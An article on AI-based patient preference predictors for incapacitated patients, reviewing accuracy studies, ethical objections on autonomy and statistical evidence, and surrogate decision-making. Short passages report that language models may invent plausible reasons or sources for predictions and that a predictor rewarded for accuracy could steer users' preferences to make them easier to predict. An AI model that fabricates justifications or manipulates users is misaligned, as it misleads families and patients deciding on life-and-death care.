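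In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could capture differences between patients choosing kidneys for transplant. Each of 605 synthetic patients made six choices between kidneys that varied in how soon they were available and how long they would work. GPT-4 predicted one of the six choices correctly 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice, 78.2% when given three and 80.0% when given five.

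These figures look good, but four more choices by the same patient raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. Much of the accuracy may come from what nearly everyone wants, such as a kidney that works for longer, rather than from what distinguishes one patient from another. A statistical formula, not real patients, produced all the answers. Real patients get tired, misread questions and change their minds, so a model that recovers a formula well may do worse with them. GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, though, and newer ones might do better.

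*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. The study used dilemmas in which two patients need the only available kidney and differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. One test put examples of a person's decisions in a language model's prompt to see whether it could then predict that person's other decisions. The examples barely helped, whereas a simple statistical model fitted to the person's decisions was right 82% of the time.

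The decisions therefore did contain information about the individual, but the language models failed to extract it. This suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for working out how a person weighs one thing against another. A P4 could use an ordinary statistical model for that, and use the language model to interview the patient and describe her present condition in the terms used in the dilemmas. The evidence is limited because the participants chose between strangers rather than deciding about their own care, and the language models date from 2024 and 2025.

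### Tests with people who could answer back

Researchers in Singapore tested a prototype AI agent called ACPAgent with 15 people in four workshops, according to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*. Participants trained the agent to act as their proxy by describing the activities they valued, their goals of care and what they would give up for more time. They then worked through five scenarios, which began with a treatable infection and ended with terminal illness and an unresolved family conflict. They had to commit to a choice before seeing the agent's recommendation. Otherwise some might have followed it, making the agent seem more accurate than it was.

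The team developing the P4 in Singapore describes its version as a "patient co-pilot" that learns from structured scenarios. Its project page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The page gives no sample size, so the figure is little evidence either way. With 15 participants, for example, it could mean that the prototype matched 13 people or, with five scenarios each, 65 of 75 choices.

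A fuller test would also include surrogates, since a predictor is meant to help them. A hypothetical test might have 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, a model trained on dilemmas, and five choices per patient, or 60 in all. The model might predict 49 of the choices correctly, compared with 33 for surrogates on their own and 37 for surrogates who have seen the model's prediction.

If the 60 choices were independent of each other, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly:

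| Who predicted | Correct out of 60 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 49 | 81.7% | 70 to 89% |
| Surrogates alone | 33 | 55.0% | 43 to 67% |
| Surrogates with the model's help | 37 | 61.7% | 49 to 73% |

The real uncertainty would be larger, because the same patient's choices tend to be correlated. A few pairs could even account for most of the 16-choice difference between the model and the unaided surrogates. Four surrogates who each got four more answers wrong than the model would produce the whole difference. Still, a gap this large would be unlikely to be due entirely to chance and would be a good reason to run a larger trial.

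A sample of 12 is too small to show how accurate the model would be for patients in general, and it can show even less about patients with unusual values. A group that makes up 5% of patients would be missing from more than half of all samples of that size. A model trained and tested on dilemmas also has an advantage that it would lose in a hospital, where decisions are not presented as clearly defined choices.

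In this example, surrogates get only four more choices right with the model's help, which is too few to distinguish a real benefit from none. Surrogates who copied the model would get 49 right. These surrogates get 37, so in at least 12 of the 60 cases they answer wrongly when the model's prediction is right.

Real surrogates could have good reasons to hold back in this way. A daughter who believes she knows her mother well has no grounds to defer to a model whose accuracy she has never seen demonstrated. If their errors are independent, then at the accuracies in the example, the model would be right in nearly 80% of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions. But five choices are far too few for her to find that out. Some surrogates might also accept the prediction but be unwilling to act on it.

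If surrogates did behave like this, improving the model would do little for patients unless surrogates could also tell when to rely on it. Testing a predictor without surrogates would then greatly overstate how much it could help in practice.

### Wording, majority views and invented reasons

Many of the published objections concern how language models behave. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin doubts that there is any reason to expect a model trained to predict the next word to predict medical preferences. He points out that climate models also make predictions, and nobody expects them to predict what patients want. The comparison is a little unfair, because people state their preferences in words, which language models are trained on and climate models are not. But he is right that calling both tasks "prediction"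 doesn't show that a model that can do one can do the other, so the case for the P4 has to rest on tests.

His more practical objection is that changes in wording that should make no difference, such as politeness or punctuation, can substantially alter a model's answers. In one study he cites, models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. Different models respond well to different phrasings, and fine-tuning can change which phrasings work. A hospital that had tested its questions on a general model could not assume that they would work on the version fine-tuned for Ms. P.

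Earp and colleagues reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that engineers can reduce the problem by asking the same question in many ways and combining the answers. This should remove much of the random variation, but not a bias that all the wordings share, such as describing dialysis by its burdens every time. Comparing the answers can also show when a prediction is unreliable. If 20 wordings produced 11 predictions that Ms. P would accept dialysis and 9 that she would refuse, her doctor should conclude that the model was of little help.

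The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worry that a model may fall back on the view most common in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite one. The kidney study shows how strong this tendency can be. In its simplest set of dilemmas, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the language models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. Dickerson and colleagues also found that the models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. These models had no information about a particular person, though, so the results describe the model a P4 starts from, before it is adapted to a patient.

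Earp and colleagues think engineers can solve the problem by adjusting how much of the model they retrain and how often they repeat the patient's text. But if engineers train the model so heavily on Ms. P's words that those words override everything else, a single remark made in grief could determine the prediction.

High average accuracy would not rule out the problem. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would accept it. Suppose that a P4 has good personal evidence about 40% of each group and predicts their choices perfectly, but predicts refusal, the majority choice, for everyone else. It will be right about those 40 patients and 42 of the other 60, so its accuracy will be 82%. But it will be wrong about 18 of the 30 patients who would accept treatment, because its predictions for them will be no more personal than those of a rule that always predicts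 refusal.

A model's stated reasons are not a reliable way to tell these cases apart, because a language model can generate a convincing reason whether or not that reason had anything to do with its prediction. Earp and colleagues quote an example in which a model predicts that John would not want to be kept alive if he could not communicate, and cites a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. John's family could judge whether the email is relevant, but the email might not exist. Even if it does, the prediction might have come from the majority view and been the same without it.

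Searching John's mailbox would show whether the email is real, but not whether it influenced the prediction. That matters a great deal if the family trusts the prediction because it came with a reason, but it may not matter much if they use the prediction only to find the email and treat the email itself as evidence.

The confident tone of generated text adds to this risk. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this and want a P4 to calculate and display its uncertainty. In the transplant study, when GPT-4 was given one earlier choice, its average stated confidence was 75.6 on a scale of 100, almost exactly its accuracy. This is encouraging, but the averages can match even if the model gives its wrong predictions the same confidence scores as its correct ones.

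### Unnecessary or unhelpful

If the email is the useful part of the prediction, the family may not need the rest. Marchegiani develops this thought into an argument that the predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a patient's records contain evidence of her own values that bears on the decision, her relatives and doctors can read it themselves. If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns learned from other people. This may also mislead the family, who will think that an answer from a model trained on her own words reflects her wishes.

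Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she had told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the original conversation, because they could see that it was recent, thoughtful and with somebody she trusted.

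In a harder version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considered withdrawing life support a sin. She later confided her doubts to a friend, but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgement. The church's view appears far more often in her messages, so a fine-tuned model would probably reproduce it. Giving more weight to private or recent messages would not help, because both views appear in private messages from the same period.

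Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search Alice's records and show the passages for and against life support word for word, with the date, the recipient and a link to the source. It could also indicate when it found nothing. But it might miss a relevant passage, and showing private messages to relatives could expose an affair, a loss of faith or somebody else's secrets. It would also leave the family to decide what mixed evidence means. Marchegiani counts this as a strength, but it may give a son and daughter who already disagree another source of disagreement.

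The dilemma is a strong objection to a P4 built from old emails and social media. It is weaker against one built from answers to structured dilemmas, because the evidence may lie in a pattern across many answers. None of Ms. P's answers about nursing homes mentions dialysis, and a retriever could show her children forty of them without the children seeing what they imply. A fitted model can combine the answers into an estimate of what she would accept. Marchegiani could reply that the children should see the estimated values, such as how many months of life her independence was worth to her, and reason from there. That would be a good way to present the result, but a person or a model would still have to estimate the values first.

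Whether prediction is unhelpful without personal evidence also depends on its purpose. A population estimate is still informative, as the calculations with Bayes' rule showed, but it should not be attributed to the patient. A sensible design would therefore label which part of a prediction came from the patient and which from other people. Marchegiani is right that fine-tuning makes this very hard. Prompting makes it easier, because engineers can remove the patient's text and see whether the prediction changes.

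Ferrario and colleagues complain that predictors merely copy advance directives, and they extend this complaint to personal models. It doesn't fully apply to the P4, because a doctor could ask the P4 about a situation that no directive covered. But a single answer to a single question still resembles a directive, whereas intensive care involves a series of decisions, and the patient's prospects change between them. If Ms. P's chance of going home fell from one in five to one in twenty overnight, her children would need to know whether the prediction had changed and how close it had been to changing.

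The Singapore co-pilot is partly a response to such criticism. According to NUS Medicine, the tool shows which values lie behind each recommendation and points out inconsistencies, so that people can use it to think about decisions over time. A patient who still has capacity could correct its mistakes. Some commentators on the P4 have similarly suggested using its predictions to draft an advance directive for the patient to edit and approve.

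Sharadin warns that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can also raise its score by making people's preferences easier to predict. Such a system could not influence an unconscious patient this way, but a co-pilot might influence someone who consults it for years. If her choices came to match its recommendations, it would be hard to tell whether the model had learned her values or she had adopted its suggestions.

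### No hospital use so far

Hospitals do not yet use personal predictors. Researchers interviewed for Belanger (2025), *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, a feature in Ars Technica, confirmed that no hospital had deployed an "AI surrogate", and none appears to have done so since. One of the researchers, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington in Seattle, was trying to change this. PC Press' *Veštačka inteligencija na bolničkoj postelji*, a Serbian report on the feature, describes his project as conceptual, with no real patients involved. His models analysed information that hospitals already collect, such as injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic data. He hoped to add conversations between patients and doctors later, and expected that such a system would not be ready for years.

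In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. They cited *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, the Swiss study of resuscitation, as an early model of a similar kind, though it did not use a language model fine-tuned on one person. For a better test, they suggested studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older data, compare them with what each person says shortly before losing capacity, and ask again if the person recovers.

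## Whether an accurate prediction respects the patient

Suppose a test of that kind found that a predictor matched patients' choices 85% of the time, while relatives matched them 68% of the time. Doctors who followed the predictor would give 17 more patients in every 100 the treatment they would have chosen. Many ethicists would still object. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications and found more arguments against AI-based predictors than for them. The count shows little about how strong the arguments are, and some concern privacy or bias, which better design might address. Others concern how doctors and families reach a decision rather than whether it matches the patient's wishes, so they would still apply if the predictor were far more accurate about Ms.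 P's wishes than her children are.

### Judging a person by statistics about a group

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compared population predictors with an old puzzle about evidence in court. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and the only question is who owns the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable eyewitness thinks the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If that witness is right 80% of the time, the chance that the Blue Bus Company owned it is still about 96%. In a civil case, Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Yet the great majority of American courts would not let her win on this evidence, even if the Blue Bus Company ran 99.9% of the blue buses.

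She has no evidence about this particular bus. Lawyers use the term "naked statistical evidence" for a figure about a group that comes with no evidence about the individual case. The fleet figures would be the same whichever company's bus had hit Jane, whereas a witness's testimony would probably depend on which company's bus it was. Similarly, a population predictor gives the same probability for Ms. P whether she would in fact accept dialysis or refuse it.

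The objection to predictors then runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to reach a serious verdict about someone from group statistics alone.
2. A population predictor reaches its verdict about a patient's wishes from group statistics alone.
3. It is therefore wrong to decide her treatment by it.

Sharadin's medical example is deliberately extreme, and he stresses that nobody proposes it. A patient has written a directive refusing extensive palliative care for exactly her current condition. The hospital gives her the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with her characteristics want it. She seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to say what the complaint is. People can be wrong about their own preferences. If directives state the writer's real preference 99% of the time, then by Bayes' rule there is still about a 94% chance that she wants the care. She could complain that the hospital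 ignored her directive, but if she wrote it only to get the treatment she prefers, the hospital has probably served that purpose better than following the directive would have.

A simpler explanation of her complaint is that the hospital overruled a decision that was hers to make. As Buchanan and Brock argued, a directive is an act by the patient as well as evidence of what she wants. The hospital would have wronged her in the same way if it had relied on her husband's opinion that she secretly wanted the care. The example shows that directives have authority, but it does not show that statistics are unfit for the purpose. Ms. P has left no directive for a predictor to overrule.

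In this paper Sharadin leans towards the view that the problem is an illusion, though later writers count him among the critics of predictors. The worry behind the first premise is that a demographic prediction treats a patient's preferences as caused by her membership of a group, when she formed them for reasons of her own. He compares this to a guest choosing wine over ale for his host because she listens to National Public Radio and he has learned that its listeners tend to prefer wine. She may feel insulted if he says only "I know you listen to NPR", as though her taste were a by-product of her listening habits, but she has no good reason to stay offended once he adds that he wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin firmly concludes only that anyone troubled by the bus case should be troubled by predictors too.

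In a 2022 paper, E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler defended the population predictor against this objection and five others. They point out that a fact can help predict a choice without causing it, and that a good predictor would use all the available evidence, including any about the individual. Relatives could also explain how the patient differed from her group, unless the hospital followed the prediction over their objections. The paper's best argument is that when a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, there is no presumption either way, so doctors have no reason to exclude any kind of evidence. A court that holds the Blue Bus Company liable, by contrast, sets aside a presumption that defendants are not liable.

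This reply works for some decisions but not all. Jardas and colleagues accept that resuscitation is the default unless there is clear reason to think the patient opposed it. The Swiss model was built only to predict whether patients would want resuscitation. A hospital that withheld it because of such a prediction would be using group statistics to set aside a presumption, much as Jane wants the court to do. The same is true of other treatments where the law requires clear and convincing evidence before a family may stop life support, as Missouri's did for Nancy Cruzan. The reply is most persuasive when a patient has no relatives or known wishes and there is no clear medical reason to prefer one option, because anyone else's guess about her wishes would also rest on little more than statistics.

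### Reasons the patient would accept

A patient may object less to statistics as such than to particular facts about her. The philosopher Stephen John gives the example of an elderly woman who has been an observant Catholic all her life. Both her age and her religion may help to predict her choice, but she might regard only her religion as a reason for it. A nominal Catholic who is active in an association for retired people might say the opposite. John's argument has this form:

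1. To respect a patient's autonomy, others must decide for reasons that she would endorse.
2. A predictor relies on facts about her that she might not endorse as reasons.
3. Following it can therefore fail to respect her, even if she gets the treatment she would have chosen.

Jardas and colleagues answer that this confuses reasons with evidence. Suppose that people born in the American Midwest are less likely than people from the Northeast to want aggressive treatment at the end of life. A doctor who uses this fact treats a patient's birthplace as evidence of what she wanted, but the doctor's reason for letting her die is her wishes, not her birthplace.

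Jardas and colleagues support this with an account of what autonomy covers. An incapacitated patient cannot direct her own life, but others can still keep it in line with her values. Not everything she cares about is part of her life, though. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed, though he would never see her again. A friend who helped the stranger would not be respecting Parfit's autonomy by doing so. Jardas and colleagues think that the stranger's success would become part of Parfit's life only if he worked for it or it affected him personally. A breathing tube affects the patient, but in their view a surrogate's reasons for agreeing to it do not.

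Jardas and colleagues test the view on the case of Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car accident. Her surrogate, Suarez, does not know what she would choose. She was not proud of her birthplace, and did not want to be treated as typical of it or have it count in decisions about her. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching her choice if Suarez enters her birthplace, and a 55% chance if he leaves it out. Jardas and colleagues think that entering it serves her autonomy. They agree that doing so goes against a wish that matters, but they do not think the wish is a matter of autonomy.

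Whether that is convincing depends on why Tilquin objects. She may believe she is unlike the people she grew up among. That objection is about accuracy, and better data could address it, since people who reject their background may well have different preferences from people attached to it. But she may accept that the 75% figure is correct and still not want anyone to decide whether she lives by looking up where she was born.

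To answer this second complaint, Jardas and colleagues must claim that other people's reasons are no part of the patient's life, which seems too strong. A woman who learned that her friends had been paid to visit her would think her life had gone worse than she had supposed, however pleasant the visits were. Their own test, that an aim becomes part of someone's life when she works for it, also counts against them. Tilquin's aim could pass this test, because she may have campaigned for years against this sort of profiling.

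Even so, the complaint would rarely justify making more mistakes. Among 100 patients like Tilquin, leaving out the birthplace would mean 20 more wrong decisions about whether to give aggressive treatment. Jardas and colleagues ask readers to imagine a game show that pays a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses all your medical preferences. Nearly everyone would want the spouse to use any clue that worked. The example somewhat favors that answer, because the prize depends only on correct guesses. But surveys suggest that most patients care more about getting the treatment they want than about how others choose it.

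### Objections to the method itself

In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) bases a separate objection on the minority of patients who care how others work out what they would want. Respect for autonomy covers these wishes as well as wishes about treatment, and Mainz sees no principled reason to rank wishes about treatment higher. A hospital that uses a predictor by default considers only patients' wishes about treatment, so it may violate their autonomy as badly as if it had ignored those wishes.

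His example is Adam, who has not spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say if he loses capacity. Adam has a brain haemorrhage. His mother thinks he would refuse life support, and all his other relatives think he would want it. His mother is right, though he never told anyone his preference. If the family leaves her out, as he would wish, he stays on life support against his will. The example does not quite fit its purpose, because a predictor could also leave his mother out and still correctly predict that he would refuse.

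The objection is clearer for patients who reject predictors altogether. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people who imagined being incapacitated after a car accident. In it, 78.9% said they would want doctors to use a predictor, and 15.2% said they would not. With the accuracies assumed at the start, using a predictor for 100 such patients would produce 17 more correct decisions, but about 15 of the patients would not have wanted it used.

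In their 2024 proposal for a personal predictor, Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals can make its use voluntary. If the 15 refused it in advance, the other 85 would still gain about 14 correct decisions. This is a good answer for anyone who is asked in time, but many people would probably never register an objection, just as most never write a directive. Doctors would then have to predict whether a silent patient would have objected, perhaps with the same predictor. Mainz worries that this leads to an infinite regress, since the patient might also have had views about how to predict her views on predictors.

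In practice the regress should stop early, because few people have views of that kind. Mainz's demand for equal treatment also supports the case for the predictor. If wishes about method deserve the same respect as wishes about treatment, doctors who know nothing else about a patient can handle both in the same way, by following the more probable wish unless wrongly following it would be much worse than wrongly going against it. At 79% to 15%, that favours using the predictor. Mainz himself recommends going on with the predictor while looking for better ways to take account of wishes about method. He notes that his objection applies to every method of predicting what patients want, and that the best-interests standard avoids it only by leaving their preferences out.

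### Having the final say

Schwan (2022), in *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor*, accepts that worries about autonomy do not rule out predictors in general. He argues that particular uses could still threaten autonomy, and that an acceptable system would need safeguards for those cases. The two parts of autonomy at stake are authenticity and sovereignty. A decision is authentic if it fits the patient's deep values, whoever makes it. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, so nobody else can supply it. Others can therefore wrong a patient by making a decision that belongs to her, even if they choose exactly what she would have chosen.

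Jardas and colleagues think sovereignty is irrelevant once a patient lacks capacity, because she can no longer direct her life. Schwan points to borderline patients. Capacity comes in degrees, and whether a patient counts as having it depends on where assessors draw the line, as it did for the Irish inpatients. Many people for whom a hospital might consult a predictor would therefore count as able to decide for themselves under another reasonable standard.

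Suppose that Ms. P is drowsy and confused but shakes her head whenever a nurse mentions dialysis, and that a predictor gives a 90% chance that she would have accepted it. Her gesture may reveal little about her lasting values, so authenticity favours dialysis. But if she still has some claim to decide for herself, even a 99% prediction would not satisfy that claim. A defender of predictors can reply that this is a reason to assess her again, explain the choice more simply or wait until she is more lucid. These are good safeguards and are compatible with using predictors, but a confident prediction might make busy staff less likely to carry them out.

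Schwan also distinguishes these worries from the case of a patient who has decided against a predictor. Jardas and colleagues agree that her opposition would count against using one, but deny that autonomy is the reason. That is hard to defend if she decided while she had capacity. A written refusal of a predictor looks much like a written refusal of a ventilator, which is widely accepted as an exercise of autonomy. Adam, who had only a strong feeling about his mother, has a weaker claim than a patient who wrote her wishes down.

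### Whether respect takes a person

Ms. P's children knew her for decades, and a model did not. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that this matters even if the model is more accurate:

1. Respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, which takes rich experience of her as a person.
2. Only another autonomous agent, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect it.
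3. A predictor has no such understanding and is not such an agent.
4. However accurate it is, a predictor therefore cannot fully respect her autonomy.

They add that a prediction could be accurate by chance. That is possible in a single case, but chance would not explain a predictor that was correct for 85% of several hundred patients.

Earp and colleagues reply that the first premise sets a higher standard for machines than for people. Suppose a surrogate correctly states what the patient wants because they discussed it recently, but does not know her reasons. Hardly anyone would say that following his account failed to respect her. Many patients cannot explain their preferences even to their own doctors. In their 2026 paper, they add the example of a grandfather who wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery. Knowing this helps even if nobody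 can say why he feels that way. They also doubt that relatives often have the understanding that Starke and Jox describe, because relatives are so frequently wrong about what patients want.

The surrogate who had the recent discussion is not a perfect parallel because, like Mr H's wife, he is passing on what the patient told him, whereas a predictor infers something she may never have said. A fairer comparison is a daughter who has noticed that her mother always turned down long hospital stays but never learned why. The mother's doctors would still want to hear about this, and would be right to give it weight. So the reply still holds, but it shows only that a prediction made without understanding can be good evidence, not that understanding adds nothing. A daughter who knew that her mother refused hospital stays to look after a sick husband would also know that this reason no longer applied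 after he died.

As for the second premise, the people who use a predictor can respect the patient even if the predictor cannot. If Ms. P's son finds an old letter about dialysis and follows it, he is respecting her, even though a letter cannot understand anything. Starke and Jox answer that surrogates could not realistically go against a predictor of proven accuracy, so the predictor would in effect make the decision. That is a serious worry about how families and hospitals would behave, but it gives no reason to think that the prediction is poor evidence. Starke and Jox themselves wanted researchers to attempt a proof of principle, and in 2025 they published the Swiss model with colleagues.

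*Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy* (Daus, 2025) describes another possible loss. On this account, autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people work out which of their preferences matter most, and facing death prompts them to do so. Relying on a predictor might deprive both patients and surrogates of that experience and weaken their integrity. This could be true of people who stop thinking about death because a model will predict their preferences. The argument is less persuasive at the bedside. Ms. P's children might gain something from working out the answer without a predictor, but that would not justify giving her a treatment she would have refused.

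### Respect for someone who used to be autonomous

Both sides have so far mostly assumed that others can respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy by choosing well for her. Annoni (2024) rejects this assumption in *It is not about autonomy*. If autonomy means governing oneself, a patient without capacity does not exercise it, even when a surrogate picks the treatment she would have picked. Giving her the right treatment is therefore different from respecting her autonomy. Annoni also argues that extending a person's agency to decisions others make for her creates problems for ordinary medical practice. For example, if a correct prediction counted as the patient's own decision, it would be unclear why doctors should wait for consent from patients who can give it.

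Annoni thinks that other goods, such as honouring a patient's unique identity and easing the burden on surrogates, can still justify hospitals' use of substituted judgment and predictors.

In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp and colleagues (2025) defended the usual view that substituted judgment respects the autonomy the patient used to have. In 2026, Earp and colleagues accepted that autonomy is not the only thing that matters in these decisions. They also observed that even cultures that prize individual autonomy less than Western ones widely agree that a patient's earlier preferences and values should carry some weight. This last point does not count against Annoni's claim, because he agrees that they should carry weight and disputes only the reason.

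A better reply is that people can respect or override someone's past decisions after she has lost the ability to make new ones, as they do with wills. This is convincing for advance directives, but less so for Ms. P, who never decided about dialysis and left only values from which others must infer a decision. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. A good substituted judgment serves autonomy if autonomy includes authenticity, but Annoni is right that it cannot if autonomy is only sovereignty.

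The choice of justification still has practical consequences. If predictors were justified only by the relief they give surrogates, a soothing but inaccurate one would be as justified as an accurate one, and a patient without relatives would have no claim to one. Honouring a patient's identity does require an accurate prediction. But it is hard to see how a population predictor honours anyone's unique identity, so Annoni's account favours personal predictors over population ones more clearly than the usual account does.

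### What personal data would change

Earp and colleagues proposed the personal predictor partly to meet objections to the population predictor. A prediction based on Ms. P's own words would be more likely to rest on things she would recognise as having shaped her preferences. This helps with some objections, but most also apply to relatives.

| Objection | Would data about the patient answer it? | Can it apply to a relative's prediction? |
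|---|---|---|
| It judges her by group statistics | Mostly, if the prediction really depends on her data | Yes, if the relative goes by what people like her usually want |
| It uses facts she would not endorse as reasons | Partly, since a model may also use clues such as her shopping | Yes, if the relative goes by his own wishes |
| She objects to the method | No, and she may object more to a search of her emails | Yes, as with Adam's mother |
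| She still has some claim to decide | No | Yes |
| It does not rest on an understanding of her reasons | No, though her words may help her family to understand them | Yes, if the relative knows what she wants but not why |
| It does not come from a person | No | No |
| Nobody else's choice can serve her autonomy | No | Yes |

The first row includes the word "mostly" because of Marchegiani's warning. If Ms. P's records contain little about illness, the predictor falls back on group statistics, but its answer still appears to come from her.

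Because relatives project their own feelings onto the patient, they do worse on the second row than critics of predictors usually acknowledge. Ms. P would probably find it stranger to base a decision about her life on her daughter's feelings about dialysis than on Ms. P's own age or religion. The only objection that applies to every predictor and to no relative is that a predictor's prediction does not come from a person. That is a reason against letting a predictor make the decision, but not against showing its prediction to Ms. P's children.

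## Who should hold the decision: relatives, doctors or a predictor

Even if Ms. P's children see a prediction of which treatment she would want, somebody still has to decide what to do about it, and she may have a preference about who that is. She might want dialysis and also want her daughter to have the final say, knowing that her daughter might refuse it. Her doctors could not learn whom she wants to decide from even a perfect prediction about dialysis.

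### How much leeway patients give their families

Many patients would let other people's judgment override their own stated wishes. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, used data from two projects at five American teaching hospitals. Patients had indicated whether, if they lost capacity, they would want doctors to follow their stated preference about resuscitation or their family and doctor to decide. Of 513 older inpatients, 70.8% chose the family and doctor, as did 78.0% of 646 seriously ill inpatients. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, found almost the same share (77%) among 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but their data came from one of the same projects, so their result adds little independent evidence.

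The question behind the 70 to 78% figure offered only two answers. Sulmasy, Hughes and colleagues allowed for degrees of control in *How would terminally ill patients have others make decisions for them* (2007). They interviewed 147 patients with cancer, heart failure or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis up to three times over six months. Most wanted decisions based on both their own wishes and their relatives' judgment, with slightly more weight on their own wishes. A patient with that view might well pick "family and doctor" if given only two answers, so the 70 to 78% probably includes many people who still want their wishes to count for a lot.

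Preferences about control also change. In the study by Sulmasy and colleagues, the average preference barely changed over three months, but only 57% of patients wanted the same degree of control at the end as at the start. Older patients were more willing to rely on relatives, while women and college graduates were less willing. As patients lived longer with their illness, they increasingly wanted doctors to follow their wishes rather than judge what was best for them.

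A writer on the palliative care blog Pallimed (2007) wondered whether the patients saw any real difference between their wishes and their best interests, since most people would choose what they thought was best for them. If they saw none, answers in the middle of the scale may show only that the question puzzled them. This doubt applies less to the resuscitation data, where patients chose between a preference they had already stated and a decision that might go against it.

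For predictors, patients' reasons for giving this leeway matter more than how many give it. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* separates the two groups that the resuscitation question had combined. In that survey, 33.9% of people who had not named a surrogate wanted doctors to decide for them, compared with 21.8% of those who had. Many of the others wanted their family to decide because they believed their family knew which treatments they would want. They care about who decides mainly as a way to get the right treatment, and they overestimate how well relatives know their wishes. If they knew that relatives are wrong about a third of the time, some might prefer a more accurate method.

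Others may have reasons that greater accuracy would not affect. A mother may want to give her children the authority to choose what they can live with, or she may want someone at the bedside to use their judgment if something happens that she could not foresee when she stated her preference. The surveys do not show how many patients fall into each group, and which group a patient belongs to may be the most useful thing to ask her while she still has capacity.

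### Accuracy and satisfaction with the procedure

Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, tested whether the procedures people prefer are also accurate. In their first study, 618 people online and 50 older people from retirement homes imagined being either an incapacitated patient or a relative, and ranked six ways to make a vital treatment decision. Both groups, in both roles, ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, followed by a family discussion aimed at consensus and then a family vote. A doctor and the relative assigned by law ranked lower, and a statistical rule that follows the majority of similar patients came last.

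The second study measured accuracy in 64 Swiss families with 253 members. One randomly chosen member of each family answered 24 questions about treatment, covering three complications in each of eight states of health. The others predicted these answers separately and then as a group.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surrogate chosen by the patient | 68% |
| Family discussion | 71% |
| Family vote | 72% |
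| Relative assigned by law | 70% |
| Family member picked at random | 67% |

These differences are too small to matter, so patients can have the human procedure they like best without losing accuracy. But when patients' preferences were divided, only discussion and voting did better than chance at distinguishing those who wanted treatment from those who did not. Individual relatives also leaned towards treatment when in doubt.

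The tie-breaking rule affected accuracy more than the choice of who decided. About 17% of the simulated votes were tied, and the researchers counted these as refusals. Counting them as acceptances would have cut accuracy from about 71% to 64%, a bigger drop than any gap in the table. A family that agrees to vote should therefore decide in advance how to treat a tie.

Frey and colleagues did not test a statistical rule, but earlier studies had found simple rules about as accurate as relatives. From this they conclude that using such a rule may mean choosing between accuracy and satisfaction. But their participants ranked a rule that would make the decision, whereas a family that uses a prediction as advice still decides. In the survey of 1,169 people mentioned earlier, nearly four in five wanted doctors to use a predictor. Both results could be right if people welcome a prediction as advice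 but dislike letting it make the decision.

Surrogates with the formal right to decide also have less control than either study assumes. Comer, Hickman and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment*, followed 363 incapacitated older patients in three American hospitals and found that 46.6% received at least one treatment or order that conflicted with the surrogate's goal for their care. Usually, the hospital's default order to attempt resuscitation remained in place although the surrogate wanted comfort care or something between comfort care and full treatment. Ten such patients received resuscitation. The share was 17.1% under a stricter definition that counted only major interventions such as surgery, ventilation and intensive care.

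Conflicts were less common when surrogates visited often and rated communication with staff highly. They were more common when two or more relatives took part in the decision (odds ratio 1.84). This may be because larger groups find it harder to give doctors a clear instruction, or because relatives gather when a case is already difficult. Either way, a better prediction would not have helped a patient whose surrogate had already made a decision that was never recorded in the patient's orders.

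### What deciding does to surrogates

*Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) provides the most complete evidence on how making treatment decisions affects surrogates. It covered 40 studies and 2,854 surrogates, more than half of them relatives. In the 11 quantitative studies, at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally as a result. The most common effects were stress, guilt about the decision and doubt about whether it had been right, and they typically lasted months and sometimes years. On GeriPal, Wendler quoted a surrogate who remembered a doctor coming into intensive care and asking him whether he wanted to kill his father that day.

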